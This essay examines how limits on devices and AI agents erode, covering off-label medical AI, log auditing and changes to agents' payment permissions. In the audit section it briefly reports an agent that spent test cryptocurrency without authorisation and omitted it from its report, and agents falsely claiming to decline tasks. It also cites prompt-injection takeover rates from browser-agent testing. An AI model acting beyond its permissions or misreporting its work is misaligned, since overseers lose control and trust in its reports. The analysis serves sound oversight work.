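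Surgeons see the successes sooner than the failures. In the Finnish study, patients with stent grafts typically went home after three days, compared with seven after open surgery. An aneurysm may take years to grow, and by then the patient may be at another hospital.

The extra failures can also be too rare for a single hospital to notice. Patients in Ramirez and colleagues' registry were typically treated at a hospital that did 18 or 19 such repairs a year. If 23% of a hospital's patients are outside the limits, it treats about four of them a year. The registry found two extra repeat procedures within two years for every 100 patients outside the limits, so a hospital of that size would see about one extra procedure every 12 years. A surgeon relying on personal experience could sincerely believe that the limits made no difference.

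Changes in training can reinforce this habit. As surgeons do fewer open repairs, trainees get less practice at them, and Schanzer and Messina urged training programmes to preserve the skill, perhaps with simulators. Bainbridge had the same worry about plant operators. If surgeons make more errors in open repair, which is the fallback, using a stent graft outside its limits becomes the better choice for more patients even though the graft has not improved.

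Companies may encourage wider use as well. Hooman Noorchashm, a device-safety campaigner quoted by Northeastern University School of Law, says that companies begin suggesting off-label uses once a product is approved. This is one advocate's view. American regulators treat off-label promotion as evidence that a company has misbranded its device. However, *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Davis, 2024) explains that they let companies give hospitals and insurers truthful information that goes beyond a device's indication. A hospital may see little difference between such information and promotion.

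Eventually the wider use becomes normal, or the official limits are widened to include it. *Expanding the EVAR Pool* reports that many centres already consider the limits for stent-grafts too conservative.

Official limits can also move in small steps. In the United States, most new devices reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, which requires the maker to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, called the predicate. The predicate may have reached the market the same way. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) describes how small differences can accumulate along such a chain, a problem known as *predicate creep*. WRDensity, an AI tool for assessing breast density, has a chain of predicates that goes back to at least 1991 and includes devices without AI. Regulators approved each step without anyone having to compare WRDensity with the first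 device in the chain.

### Imaging software outside its clearance

A surgeon who measures a neck angle of 62 degrees knows that it is over the limit. Imaging software often doesn't show its user that a patient is outside the indications. It may accept any image in a suitable format and return a result that looks the same whether or not the patient resembles the people in its training data. For instance, if a hospital runs a child's X-ray through a tool cleared only for adults, the score may look ordinary.

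A new scanner can have a similar effect. Paragon Health Institute's *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that different machines can produce different colours, contrast and resolution for the same patient. A radiologist may hardly notice the change, but it alters the numbers the model receives. A clearance need not name every scanner, so using a new one may not legally be off-label, though the risk is much the same.

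A change of task is harder still to detect, because the software does what it did before. Kim's example is Brainomix 360 Triage Stroke, which alerts a doctor to scans with possible signs of stroke so that the doctor looks at them first. It is not cleared for diagnosis, but if its alerts are usually right, doctors might begin to treat an alert as a diagnosis, or the lack of an alert as an all-clear. Kim presents this as a possibility, not as something observed with this product.

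A tool can also be used outside its clearance if it is used at the wrong point in the work. Some tools are "second readers", meant to check a scan after a radiologist has formed an opinion. If the radiologist looks at the software's marks first, the tool is being used as a first reader, though its log could be identical in both cases.

Doctors also have less information for judging whether an off-label use of AI is safe. Kim compares a catheter, whose diameter and flow rate a doctor can match to a vein, with a drug, whose effects nobody can work out without trying it on patients. An AI model is closer to the drug. In 2024 Krishnamoorthy, Sjoding and Wiens distinguished two ways to evaluate an off-label use of AI. Evaluators can test the model on enough cases of the new kind, or they can reason about how the new use differs from the approved one. The second method works only if people understand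 how the model reaches its answers.

### What researchers have measured

Kim and Davis both warn about off-label use of AI devices, but neither estimates how common it is. They rely on reasoning, the history of other devices, and research into related problems.

One such problem is that AI systems can lose accuracy on unfamiliar images. Kim cites a 2022 review of 86 AI systems for radiology, 70 of which performed worse on data from sources not used to develop them. For about half of the systems the drop was 5% or less, but for a few it was more than 20%. These tests covered the systems' intended tasks, so they do not measure off-label use, but they suggest that a new hospital or scanner can affect performance even when the task stays the same.

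Marketing that does not match a device's clearance can also lead to use beyond its indications. Davis cites a study of 119 cleared devices. For 15 of them, the company's website described AI or machine-learning features that the clearance did not mention, and the study found the status of another 8 debatable. A hospital therefore cannot always tell from the marketing what the regulator examined, though these findings do not show that anyone used the devices off-label.

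Hospitals could measure some off-label use themselves. Medical image files usually record the patient's age and the scanner model, so software could check both against the tool's instructions. But the files do not record whether a doctor treated an alert as a diagnosis. To find that out, someone would have to watch doctors at work or compare their decisions with and without the tool.

### Proposals for regulating it

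Davis wants the FDA to create a separate approval process for AI devices. Manufacturers would have to consider foreseeable off-label uses, assess the risks and disclose them in the user manual. Davis would put these duties in a binding rule, with continued monitoring after approval and a review perhaps every five years. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, would help set transparency standards, and state medical boards could require training in AI.

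Assessing foreseeable uses in advance is sensible because the manufacturer knows more than a hospital does about the model's training data. The user manual is a weaker safeguard. Davis relies on *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a 2017 case about a surgical robot. The robot's manual warned against using it to remove the prostates of obese patients, but a surgeon who had received the warning operated on one anyway, and the patient suffered serious complications and later died. Washington's supreme court ruled that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. The ruling could prevent harm, because a hospital can refuse to let its surgeons perform such an operation.

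Kim focuses on testing. By Kim's count, 1,195 of 1,247 AI devices on the American market came through the 510(k) pathway, and a 2024 study found that only 3% of approved AI devices disclosed a clinical trial. Kim proposes that an AI device should count as equivalent to an earlier one only if it performs at least as well on recent data not used in its training, and wants trials in real clinics, partly to find out how doctors actually use these tools. Kim also considers having the FDA regulate medical AI as it regulates drugs, but thinks neither its drug centre nor its device centre is likely to suit the technology in the long term, and favours a new centre for medical AI.

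Kim would also let the FDA refuse clearance because of likely uses beyond the one the manufacturer proposes. This would address a weakness, since a company can currently choose a modest intended use for a very capable model. But the power would need careful limits. A triage tool has to recognise strokes to flag them, so nearly every useful triage tool could also be used for diagnosis. Refusing them all would delay treatment for patients whose scans the tools would have moved up the queue.

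The Paragon Health Institute, a think tank, prefers a voluntary check on each case. Before the AI examines a scan, separate software would compare the image with the data used to train and test the AI. If the image were an outlier, the doctor could skip the AI, get a further check on its answer, or trust the answer less. This way of excluding cases does not depend on the model's own confidence, so it could catch an unusual patient or scanner even when that confidence is high. It would not catch a doctor who used a triage alert as a diagnosis, because the image would not be an outlier.

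### Whether to allow any off-label use of imaging AI

Some specialists would rule out off-label use entirely. The European Society of Thoracic Imaging's guide, *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging* (2023), calls it unethical and unacceptable to use AI for a task it was not designed for, or to use AI designed as a second reader as a first reader, because either could endanger patients.

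In a paper on the ethics of off-label use, Whitney and colleagues accept that it can be medically and ethically problematic but argue that a complete ban could deprive patients of real benefits. They favour shared responsibility, in which developers, healthcare organisations, clinicians, and patients or their representatives agree in advance on how to make a particular off-label use safe. Each party may leave the checking to the others, so the agreement should name the person who collects the results and can stop the use.

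The argument for an exception is strongest when the alternative is poor. Suppose a small hospital has no radiologist at night, and its stroke-alert software is cleared only for adults. A 16-year-old arrives with a possible stroke. If the hospital runs the scan through the software and an alert leads staff to call a specialist at home, the patient may be treated hours earlier. If the alert is false, the specialist has been woken unnecessarily.

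The hospital could therefore let an alert speed up a review, but forbid staff to delay one because there was no alert. This ban would be hard to enforce because staff may find the lack of an alert reassuring, as the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment may have done. To limit this risk, before seeing the software's result, the doctor on duty could decide whether to call the specialist, and then use the result only to change a "no" to a "yes".

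## Watching the boundary and deciding when to move it

A boundary that works when an AI system launches can fail months later without anyone deciding to change it. Surgeons stretched the limits on stent grafts a few degrees at a time, and an AI system's limits can shift in similarly small steps. An organisation therefore has to keep checking the boundary. It also needs a way to move it deliberately, because as models improve, some exclusions may block useful work without preventing any harm.

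### Four routes of erosion

Each route leaves different signs and needs a different response.

| Route | Example | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users cross the line | A nurse asks a note-writing tool which antibiotic to give | Excluded jobs in a sample of logs | Find out why, then block the request or speed up the fallback |
| The supplier widens it | An update lets an agent pay without asking | A fixed set of excluded requests gets new results | Hold the update, or switch off the new ability |
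| Permitted work comes to contain the forbidden part | Summaries start to name a probable diagnosis | Reviewers compare outputs with the reason for the rule | Define the permitted subtask more narrowly |
| Conditions change around it | A clinic buys a new scanner | The mix of cases shifts, or errors rise in checked cases | Send the affected cases to people until tests are complete |

Reminding users of the rule does little if they cross the line because the fallback takes three days.

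An organisation can easily miss it when the supplier changes the system, because its own rules and contract stay the same. The cheapest protection is to keep a few hundred excluded requests and rerun them after every update. The set needs new entries from time to time, since users will find wordings that it doesn't include.

Gradual changes in permitted work are the hardest to detect. If a system is allowed to summarise but not to diagnose, each summary may look acceptable, and a reviewer who only checks whether the system was summarising will pass them all. The reviewer has to know why the organisation excluded diagnosis and ask whether the summaries now create the same risk.

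### Rasmussen's account of drift

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997) why such changes tend to go in one direction. He pictured work as moving within a space with three edges. Beyond one edge the organisation goes bankrupt, beyond another the workload is more than staff can bear, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe. Managers push away from bankruptcy by asking for more output at lower cost. Staff push away from overwork by finding easier ways to do the job. Both pressures tend to move the work towards the edge of safety.

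This can happen without anyone intending it. People try small variations in how they work, which Rasmussen compared to the random motion of molecules in a gas, and they keep the ones that save time or money. They see the savings every day but rarely see an accident. If a system has several safeguards, dropping one usually has no visible effect because the others still work. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, after the people responsible for its design, schedule and loading had each made decisions without seeing how they combined.

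Suppose a clinic forbids its AI assistant to change doses, and the doctors who make the changes have a three-day queue. A nurse discovers that asking the assistant to "update the medication list" puts a new dose in the record within a minute. Nothing goes wrong, so her colleagues do the same. The queue gets shorter, and a manager moves one of the doctors to other work. Restoring the exclusion would now mean a five-day wait instead of three, which makes it harder than keeping the exclusion would have been.

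Rasmussen doubted that stricter instructions would solve the problem, because the pressures are constant and a safety campaign works only while it lasts. Off-label fentanyl prescriptions in Valencia fit this pattern, as they fell during the pharmacists' second review and began to rise soon after it ended. He also warned that people may use up an extra safety margin, as drivers do if they respond to better brakes by driving faster. He proposed making the edge visible to the people working near it and letting them practise handling situations there.

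The model is qualitative. It does not predict how fast work will drift, and people can fit almost any accident to it afterwards. It is more useful for choosing what to monitor. An organisation can track the burden that obeying an exclusion puts on staff, such as waiting time, and expect more excluded work to reach the AI system when that burden grows.

### Auditing a sample of logs

Someone can look for violations by reading a random sample of the system's logs. If 1% of jobs contain a violation, reading 299 random logs gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹). Finding rarer violations takes a much larger sample.

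| Share of jobs that are violations | Logs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If all 299 logs are clean, the organisation can claim with 95% confidence that violations occur in less than 1% of jobs. An assistant that does 10,000 jobs a month could still be committing almost 100 violations a month. If the sample contains one violation, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

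The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every violation. A reader who misses half of them needs 598 logs for the same assurance. Adding a few known violations to the sample, unmarked, and counting how many the reader catches helps estimate the miss rate.

Spreading the audit over time saves effort but delays discovery. Reviewers who read 50 logs a month have about a 40% chance of seeing a problem that affects 1% of logs in any given month, and they need six months to reach a 95% chance of having seen it at least once. By then the assistant in the example would have committed 600 violations.

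Measuring a trend takes far more reading than finding a single violation. The organisation needs about 2,300 logs from before a rise from 1% to 2%, and another 2,300 from after it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. Few organisations will read that many by hand, so most will have to combine a software search with a smaller random sample, as they would to measure the leak rate.

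The organisation should decide in advance how it will respond to each audit result. One harmless violation in 299 might call for a conversation with the user, while one deleted customer record might justify removing the assistant's access that day. Without such a rule, a busy manager can explain away each violation as an isolated case, and the audit gradually becomes less effective, as other safeguards do.

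### What the logs miss

An audit of the assistant's logs will not reveal work that people have moved to another tool. When the assistant refuses to suggest a dose, a nurse can ask a chatbot on her phone. The logs will then show fewer excluded requests, which looks like better compliance.

Counting the work itself can reveal the gap. Suppose the clinic used to make 500 dose changes a month. After the exclusion, doctors make 340 a month and the logs record 20 that the assistant made anyway. The assistant's leak rate is 4%, but another 140 changes are unaccounted for. Some patients may no longer need a change, some may have given up waiting, and some may be getting new doses from another AI system. If that last group accounts for all 140, AI systems are still doing 32% of the excluded work, mostly without the clinic's safeguards.

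To check whether staff are using other chatbots for the excluded work, the clinic can phone some of the patients who would have been due for a change, or ask staff anonymously which tools they use. Blocking other chatbots on the clinic's computers would stop some of this use, but nurses could still reach them on their phones. A faster queue for doctors would remove much of the reason to use them.

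Logs also don't show what people do with an answer, such as treating a summary as a diagnosis, so auditing logs cannot replace watching people work.

An agent's own account of its work is even less reliable than its log. Liu and colleagues found that agents falsely reported declining a task. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without authorisation and left the spending out of its report. An auditor needs a record that the agent cannot edit, such as the wallet's transaction history.

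### How agents' limits have moved

OpenAI and Anthropic have revised the limits on what their agents may do with money several times since January 2025. Account transfers and stock trades have mostly stayed forbidden, while purchases have usually been allowed if the user confirms them. Relaxing the rule on purchases therefore does not by itself relax the rule on transfers.

| Date | System | Transfers and trades | Purchases |
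|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | Model refuses | User confirms |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Model refuses | User confirms |
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome (pilot) | Financial sites blocked | User confirms |
| August 2026 | Claude in Chrome | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| November 2026 | Claude in Chrome | Trades forbidden; asks before opening financial sites | Not named in the safety page's list of bans |
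| November 2026 | Dots with ChatGPT Wallet | Wallet pays businesses only | User approves with a security check |

OpenAI released Operator to a limited group to monitor real use closely. It said Operator would refuse banking transactions at "this early stage", which left room to relax the rule later. OpenAI kept the ban in ChatGPT agent, which was also meant to refuse gambling and purchases of regulated goods. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) repeated the earlier rule against automating stock trades.

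OpenAI said it might revisit some of ChatGPT agent's limits: the requirement that users watch the agent on sensitive sites, the restrictions on the command line's internet access, and the disabling of memory. It did not say this about the ban on transfers. Such statements help customers see which safeguards may disappear in a later version.

### From a trained rule to an adjustable one

OpenAI next changed who decides when an agent must ask for confirmation. It had trained a single confirmation policy into its earlier models. According to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to follow a platform policy for high-risk actions and a second policy that developers can write for their own products. OpenAI can now correct its policy quickly when it finds a problem, without retraining the model.

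The flexibility also lets developers ask for fewer confirmations. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* presents custom policies as a way to suit different risk tolerances. The system card lists "requesting unnecessary confirmations" among the faults OpenAI tests for. Testing for this is reasonable, since people stop reading prompts that appear too often, but it is also the kind of pressure Rasmussen described.

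OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* sorts actions into three levels. The user must take over for the last step of a password change and for bypassing a safety barrier such as a browser warning. The agent must ask immediately before deleting data, sending messages, taking medical-care actions or confirming financial transactions. For lower-risk steps, such as logging in to a site that the user asked it to visit, permission in the original request is enough. The guide treats financial transactions as actions to confirm rather than refuse, and it doesn't distinguish buying shoes from moving money between accounts. Because it is advice to developers, it doesn't show that ChatGPT itself will make transfers.

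Other products let users or their colleagues turn off some approval requests. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes options ranging from allowing one action to always allowing supported actions in a connected personal account, though "always allow" is unavailable for actions that need extra safety review. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* says that actions that change data require human approval by default, but an agent's author can change this setting. An organisation that checked only the default would overestimate how often people approve actions, so its audit should include the settings in use.

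### Dots and the Wallet

OpenAI's dots are agents that run continuously, each on its own computer, and work in the apps the user connects. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot may do by itself. Part of the permitted scope therefore depends on a user who may never have considered how often the agent makes mistakes.

In November 2026 OpenAI added a way for dots to pay. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises a security check for every purchase and limits the first release to American subscribers on the Pro plan. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The payment network issues a token only after this approval. The token is a substitute card number with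 its own security code and expiry date, and neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card.

This is stricter than the confirmations in Operator, which depended on the model to request them. A later version of Operator requested confirmation before every financial transaction in OpenAI's test set, but a test set cannot cover every checkout page. With the Wallet, an agent that skips confirmation has no token to pay with. It might still be able to buy something outside the Wallet, through a shop account in which the user has saved a card.

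OpenAI plans to loosen the rule later. Constantin reports that the company expects users eventually to let the agent handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, also reports that the goal is to give agents more control. In June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) had already described a deal meant to let agents pay without a manual checkout each time.

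A spending cap limits how much an error can cost, but it doesn't make errors less frequent. The two companies also mentioned paying business invoices as a later use. An agent that pays an invoice sends money to whoever the invoice names, so a wrong or forged invoice creates much the same risk as an account transfer. Permitted purchases could therefore expand to include most of what the ban on transfers was meant to prevent, without anyone lifting the ban.

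### The current rule on transfers

OpenAI's clearest ban on account transfers is in the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page online in September 2026, still mentions refusals of disallowed tasks, but its safety summary doesn't list them. OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, updated in late October 2026, covers a different feature and says ChatGPT can read a user's connected accounts but cannot move money, pay bills, make trades, or open or close accounts.

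Neither rule determines what a dot may do. The Wallet does not change whether transfers are allowed either, because it is for paying businesses by card. A company that wants to prevent transfers should therefore not infer a ban from another product with the same brand. It can withhold the bank login or give the agent an account that can only read balances.

### Anthropic's browser agent

Anthropic has both loosened and tightened its limits. In August 2025 it gave 1,000 subscribers a pilot browser extension that let its model Claude click and type on websites. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025), the pilot blocked financial sites and asked the user before high-risk actions such as purchases.

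A year later, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* listed three modes. Claude could ask before each action, screen its own actions and ask only when needed, or skip approvals. The guide prohibited purchases, financial transactions and trades in all three. If both descriptions are accurate, Anthropic had gone from requiring confirmation for purchases to banning them, while giving users more freedom elsewhere. A fixed list of bans limits the damage a user can do by choosing the most permissive mode.

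By November 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* said that Claude asks for permission before opening financial sites, which were no longer a blocked category. The page still banned stock trading and investment transactions. It did not list purchases among its bans, but its list was shorter than the one on another page, so the omission is weak evidence that Anthropic had lifted that ban. Anthropic also strongly advised users not to manage financial accounts with the tool. Opening a bank's website is a separate subtask from moving money there, but once Claude may open the site, preventing it from moving money depends much more on the model's refusals.

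The rule also varies between Anthropic's own products. The extension's guide prohibits financial transactions, while *Computer use*, Anthropic's guidance for developers, recommends that a person confirm them. An organisation that switches from the extension to its own software built on Claude would lose the ban unless it wrote one itself.

### Businesses that block agents

Some companies limit what outside AI agents can do on their services. Constantin reports that United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it would block agents from booking tickets, that Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, and that Schwab and JPMorgan are blocking them too. These limits hold even if an agent's developer relaxes its own, but they serve the companies' interests, which may have little to do with users' safety.

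A website has to recognise an agent to block it. According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, OpenAI's agent attaches a cryptographic signature to every web request, while another part of the request can look as if it came from an ordinary Chrome browser. A site can identify the agent by checking signatures, but may miss it if it looks only at the browser's name. Blocking based on signatures also affects only agents whose developers choose to sign requests, so a customer whose signed agent is blocked might switch to one that hides what it is.

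OpenAI has published advice to businesses on letting its agents through firewalls. The advice is useful because websites can block legitimate agents by accident. But an organisation that relies on a bank's block to enforce its own exclusion could lose that protection if the bank lifts the block.

### Whether evidence came first

The most relevant published figures on a change in access come from Anthropic's browser agent. During the pilot, hidden instructions in web pages and emails took over the agent in 23.6% of test attacks without safeguards and 11.2% with them. The company wanted these rates much closer to zero before a wider release. By November 2026 it reported a rate below 0.08% for a newer configuration. The tests differed, so the rates are not directly comparable, but the drop is large and the company had announced its aim beforehand.

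However, it had not announced a target number, and the results cover only attacks, not how often Claude would misread a balance or pay the wrong bill when nobody was trying to trick it. They are reasonable evidence for letting Claude open more websites but poor evidence for letting it move money.

When OpenAI made the confirmation policy adjustable, it ran an improved confirmation test on GPT-5.4 and earlier models. Such a test can show whether a model asks for confirmation when its instructions require it, but judging whether the thousands of policies developers might write are safe would require data from their products.

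OpenAI plans to start small with the Wallet and learn from use, which is sensible while a person still approves each purchase. Deciding when to let users drop that approval is harder, and the Wallet could supply much of the evidence. Each time a user rejects a proposed purchase because the agent chose the wrong item, OpenAI learns of an error that would have gone through without approval. The share of proposed purchases rejected for this reason would be a rough minimum for the error rate, since users also approve some mistakes. If OpenAI published this share for each type of purchase, customers could judge the change for themselves.

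### Reopening an excluded subtask

An organisation that wants to lift an exclusion should first write down what result would justify doing so. Suppose an office forbids its assistant to issue refunds, and staff get 3% of refunds wrong. The office decides to let the assistant issue refunds only if it can show with 95% confidence that the assistant's error rate is below 3%. Setting this threshold in advance keeps the office from accepting a disappointing result because it has already paid for the software. If some errors are worse than others, the office should add a separate rule, such as no refund of more than ten times the right amount.

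It can then run the assistant *in shadow*, where the assistant decides the same refunds as the staff but its decisions have no effect. This side-by-side comparison gives *e* and *h* for the same jobs, so it also tests whether the staff really get only 3% wrong.

A trial with too few cases will usually keep a good assistant out. With 99 cases, the assistant passes only if it makes no errors, so one with a true error rate of 1%, which is much better than the staff's, would have a 37% chance of passing. With 500 cases, it can make up to 8 errors and still pass. The same assistant would then pass 93% of the time, while one no better than the staff would pass about 3.5% of the time.

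The organisation also has to count how many versions it tests. If it tests a new one every month and none is better than the staff, there is about a 35% chance that at least one will pass in a year. As when testing many thresholds or subtasks, it can require stronger evidence for each attempt or use a second set of cases.

A shadow trial is less informative for agents that work in several steps, because the assistant's first action has no effect and nobody sees how it would have handled the consequences. People may also behave differently once the assistant's decisions count, for example by describing their purchases more favourably to get a refund. The next stage is therefore a small live release, perhaps limited to refunds under $50 for a tenth of customers.

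The live stage needs rules for both stopping and expanding. The office could have staff handle refunds again if the assistant makes 6 errors in its first 200 refunds. This rule would be triggered less than 2% of the time if the assistant's true error rate were 1%, and 94% of the time if it were 5%. One severe error should stop the release immediately, because more of them could be expensive.

The office can return the work to staff only if they can still do it. If it dismisses its refund team after the first good month, it can no longer reverse the decision, even if its plan allows for that. Bainbridge's argument about lost practice applies here, so the office should keep giving staff some refunds to process after the release succeeds. It should also keep the old software version and permissions ready to restore.

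When errors are severe, the office can restore an exclusion after far fewer than 500 cases, because it can run the full trial while people do the work.

### Change plans for medical devices

American medical device law has a formal version of advance criteria. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with the device. If the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again each time. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI devices two years later.

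A plan has three parts. The first describes the changes, such as retraining a model on new data or accepting images from another make of scanner. The second is a protocol for developing and testing these changes, including the performance the new version must reach. The third assesses the benefits and risks and explains how the tests will control the risks. If a new version doesn't reach the required performance, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan.

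Changes made under these plans have to keep the device within its intended use. A maker of stroke-triage software could use a plan to improve the accuracy of its alerts, but not to turn the alerts into diagnoses. The plan makes it easier to improve the device inside the boundary, but crossing it still requires a new application. The plan cannot prevent doctors from treating an alert as a diagnosis, because that is a change in how the hospital uses the software.

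Utah's contract with Doctronic has stages but no passing scores, so the state can decide after seeing the results whether they are good enough. A change plan sets the targets at authorisation. This is less flexible, since a target that seemed sensible then may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Developers of general-purpose agents have neither arrangement for purchases and transfers, but a large customer could write a change plan into its contract. The supplier would list the permissions it may widen, the tests each change must pass and the notice it will give.

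### Waymo's step onto freeways

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has moved a boundary in stages. For years its public service kept to ordinary streets, while its cars drove on freeways only with a trained person behind the wheel. In January 2024 Waymo began driverless freeway trips in Phoenix for employees only, and it later did the same in other cities. In November 2025 it opened freeway trips to some public riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and planned to add more riders gradually.

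The sequence has most of the elements of a justified reopening. Test drivers could take over at first, employees then accepted the risk before customers did, and the company could return to street routes at any time by changing the map. Unlike a human's skills, this fallback did not get worse with disuse. The published evidence was weaker, because Waymo's main comparison with human drivers at the time, covering 56.7 million driverless miles, measured crashes on ordinary streets. Outsiders could not use it to calculate how safe the cars would be at 65 mph, where stopping takes longer and a crash does more harm.

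Keeping cars off freeways had its own risks. Passengers instead took longer trips through junctions and past cyclists and pedestrians. Human drivers have fewer fatal crashes per mile on freeways than on most other roads, so the exclusion may have moved some trips to more dangerous roads. The right comparison was between the whole freeway trip and the whole street trip that replaced it.

No staged release of this size could have established the rate of fatal crashes beforehand. Showing with 95% confidence that a car causes fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles without one. Waymo had to infer the risk of fatal crashes from simulation, test-track work and less severe events, such as minor crashes and hard braking. Those inferences can be wrong if fatal crashes have different causes from the more common ones. When the evidence for a wider scope has to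 be indirect, the company should publish it before the change, along with the result that would make it reverse the change.
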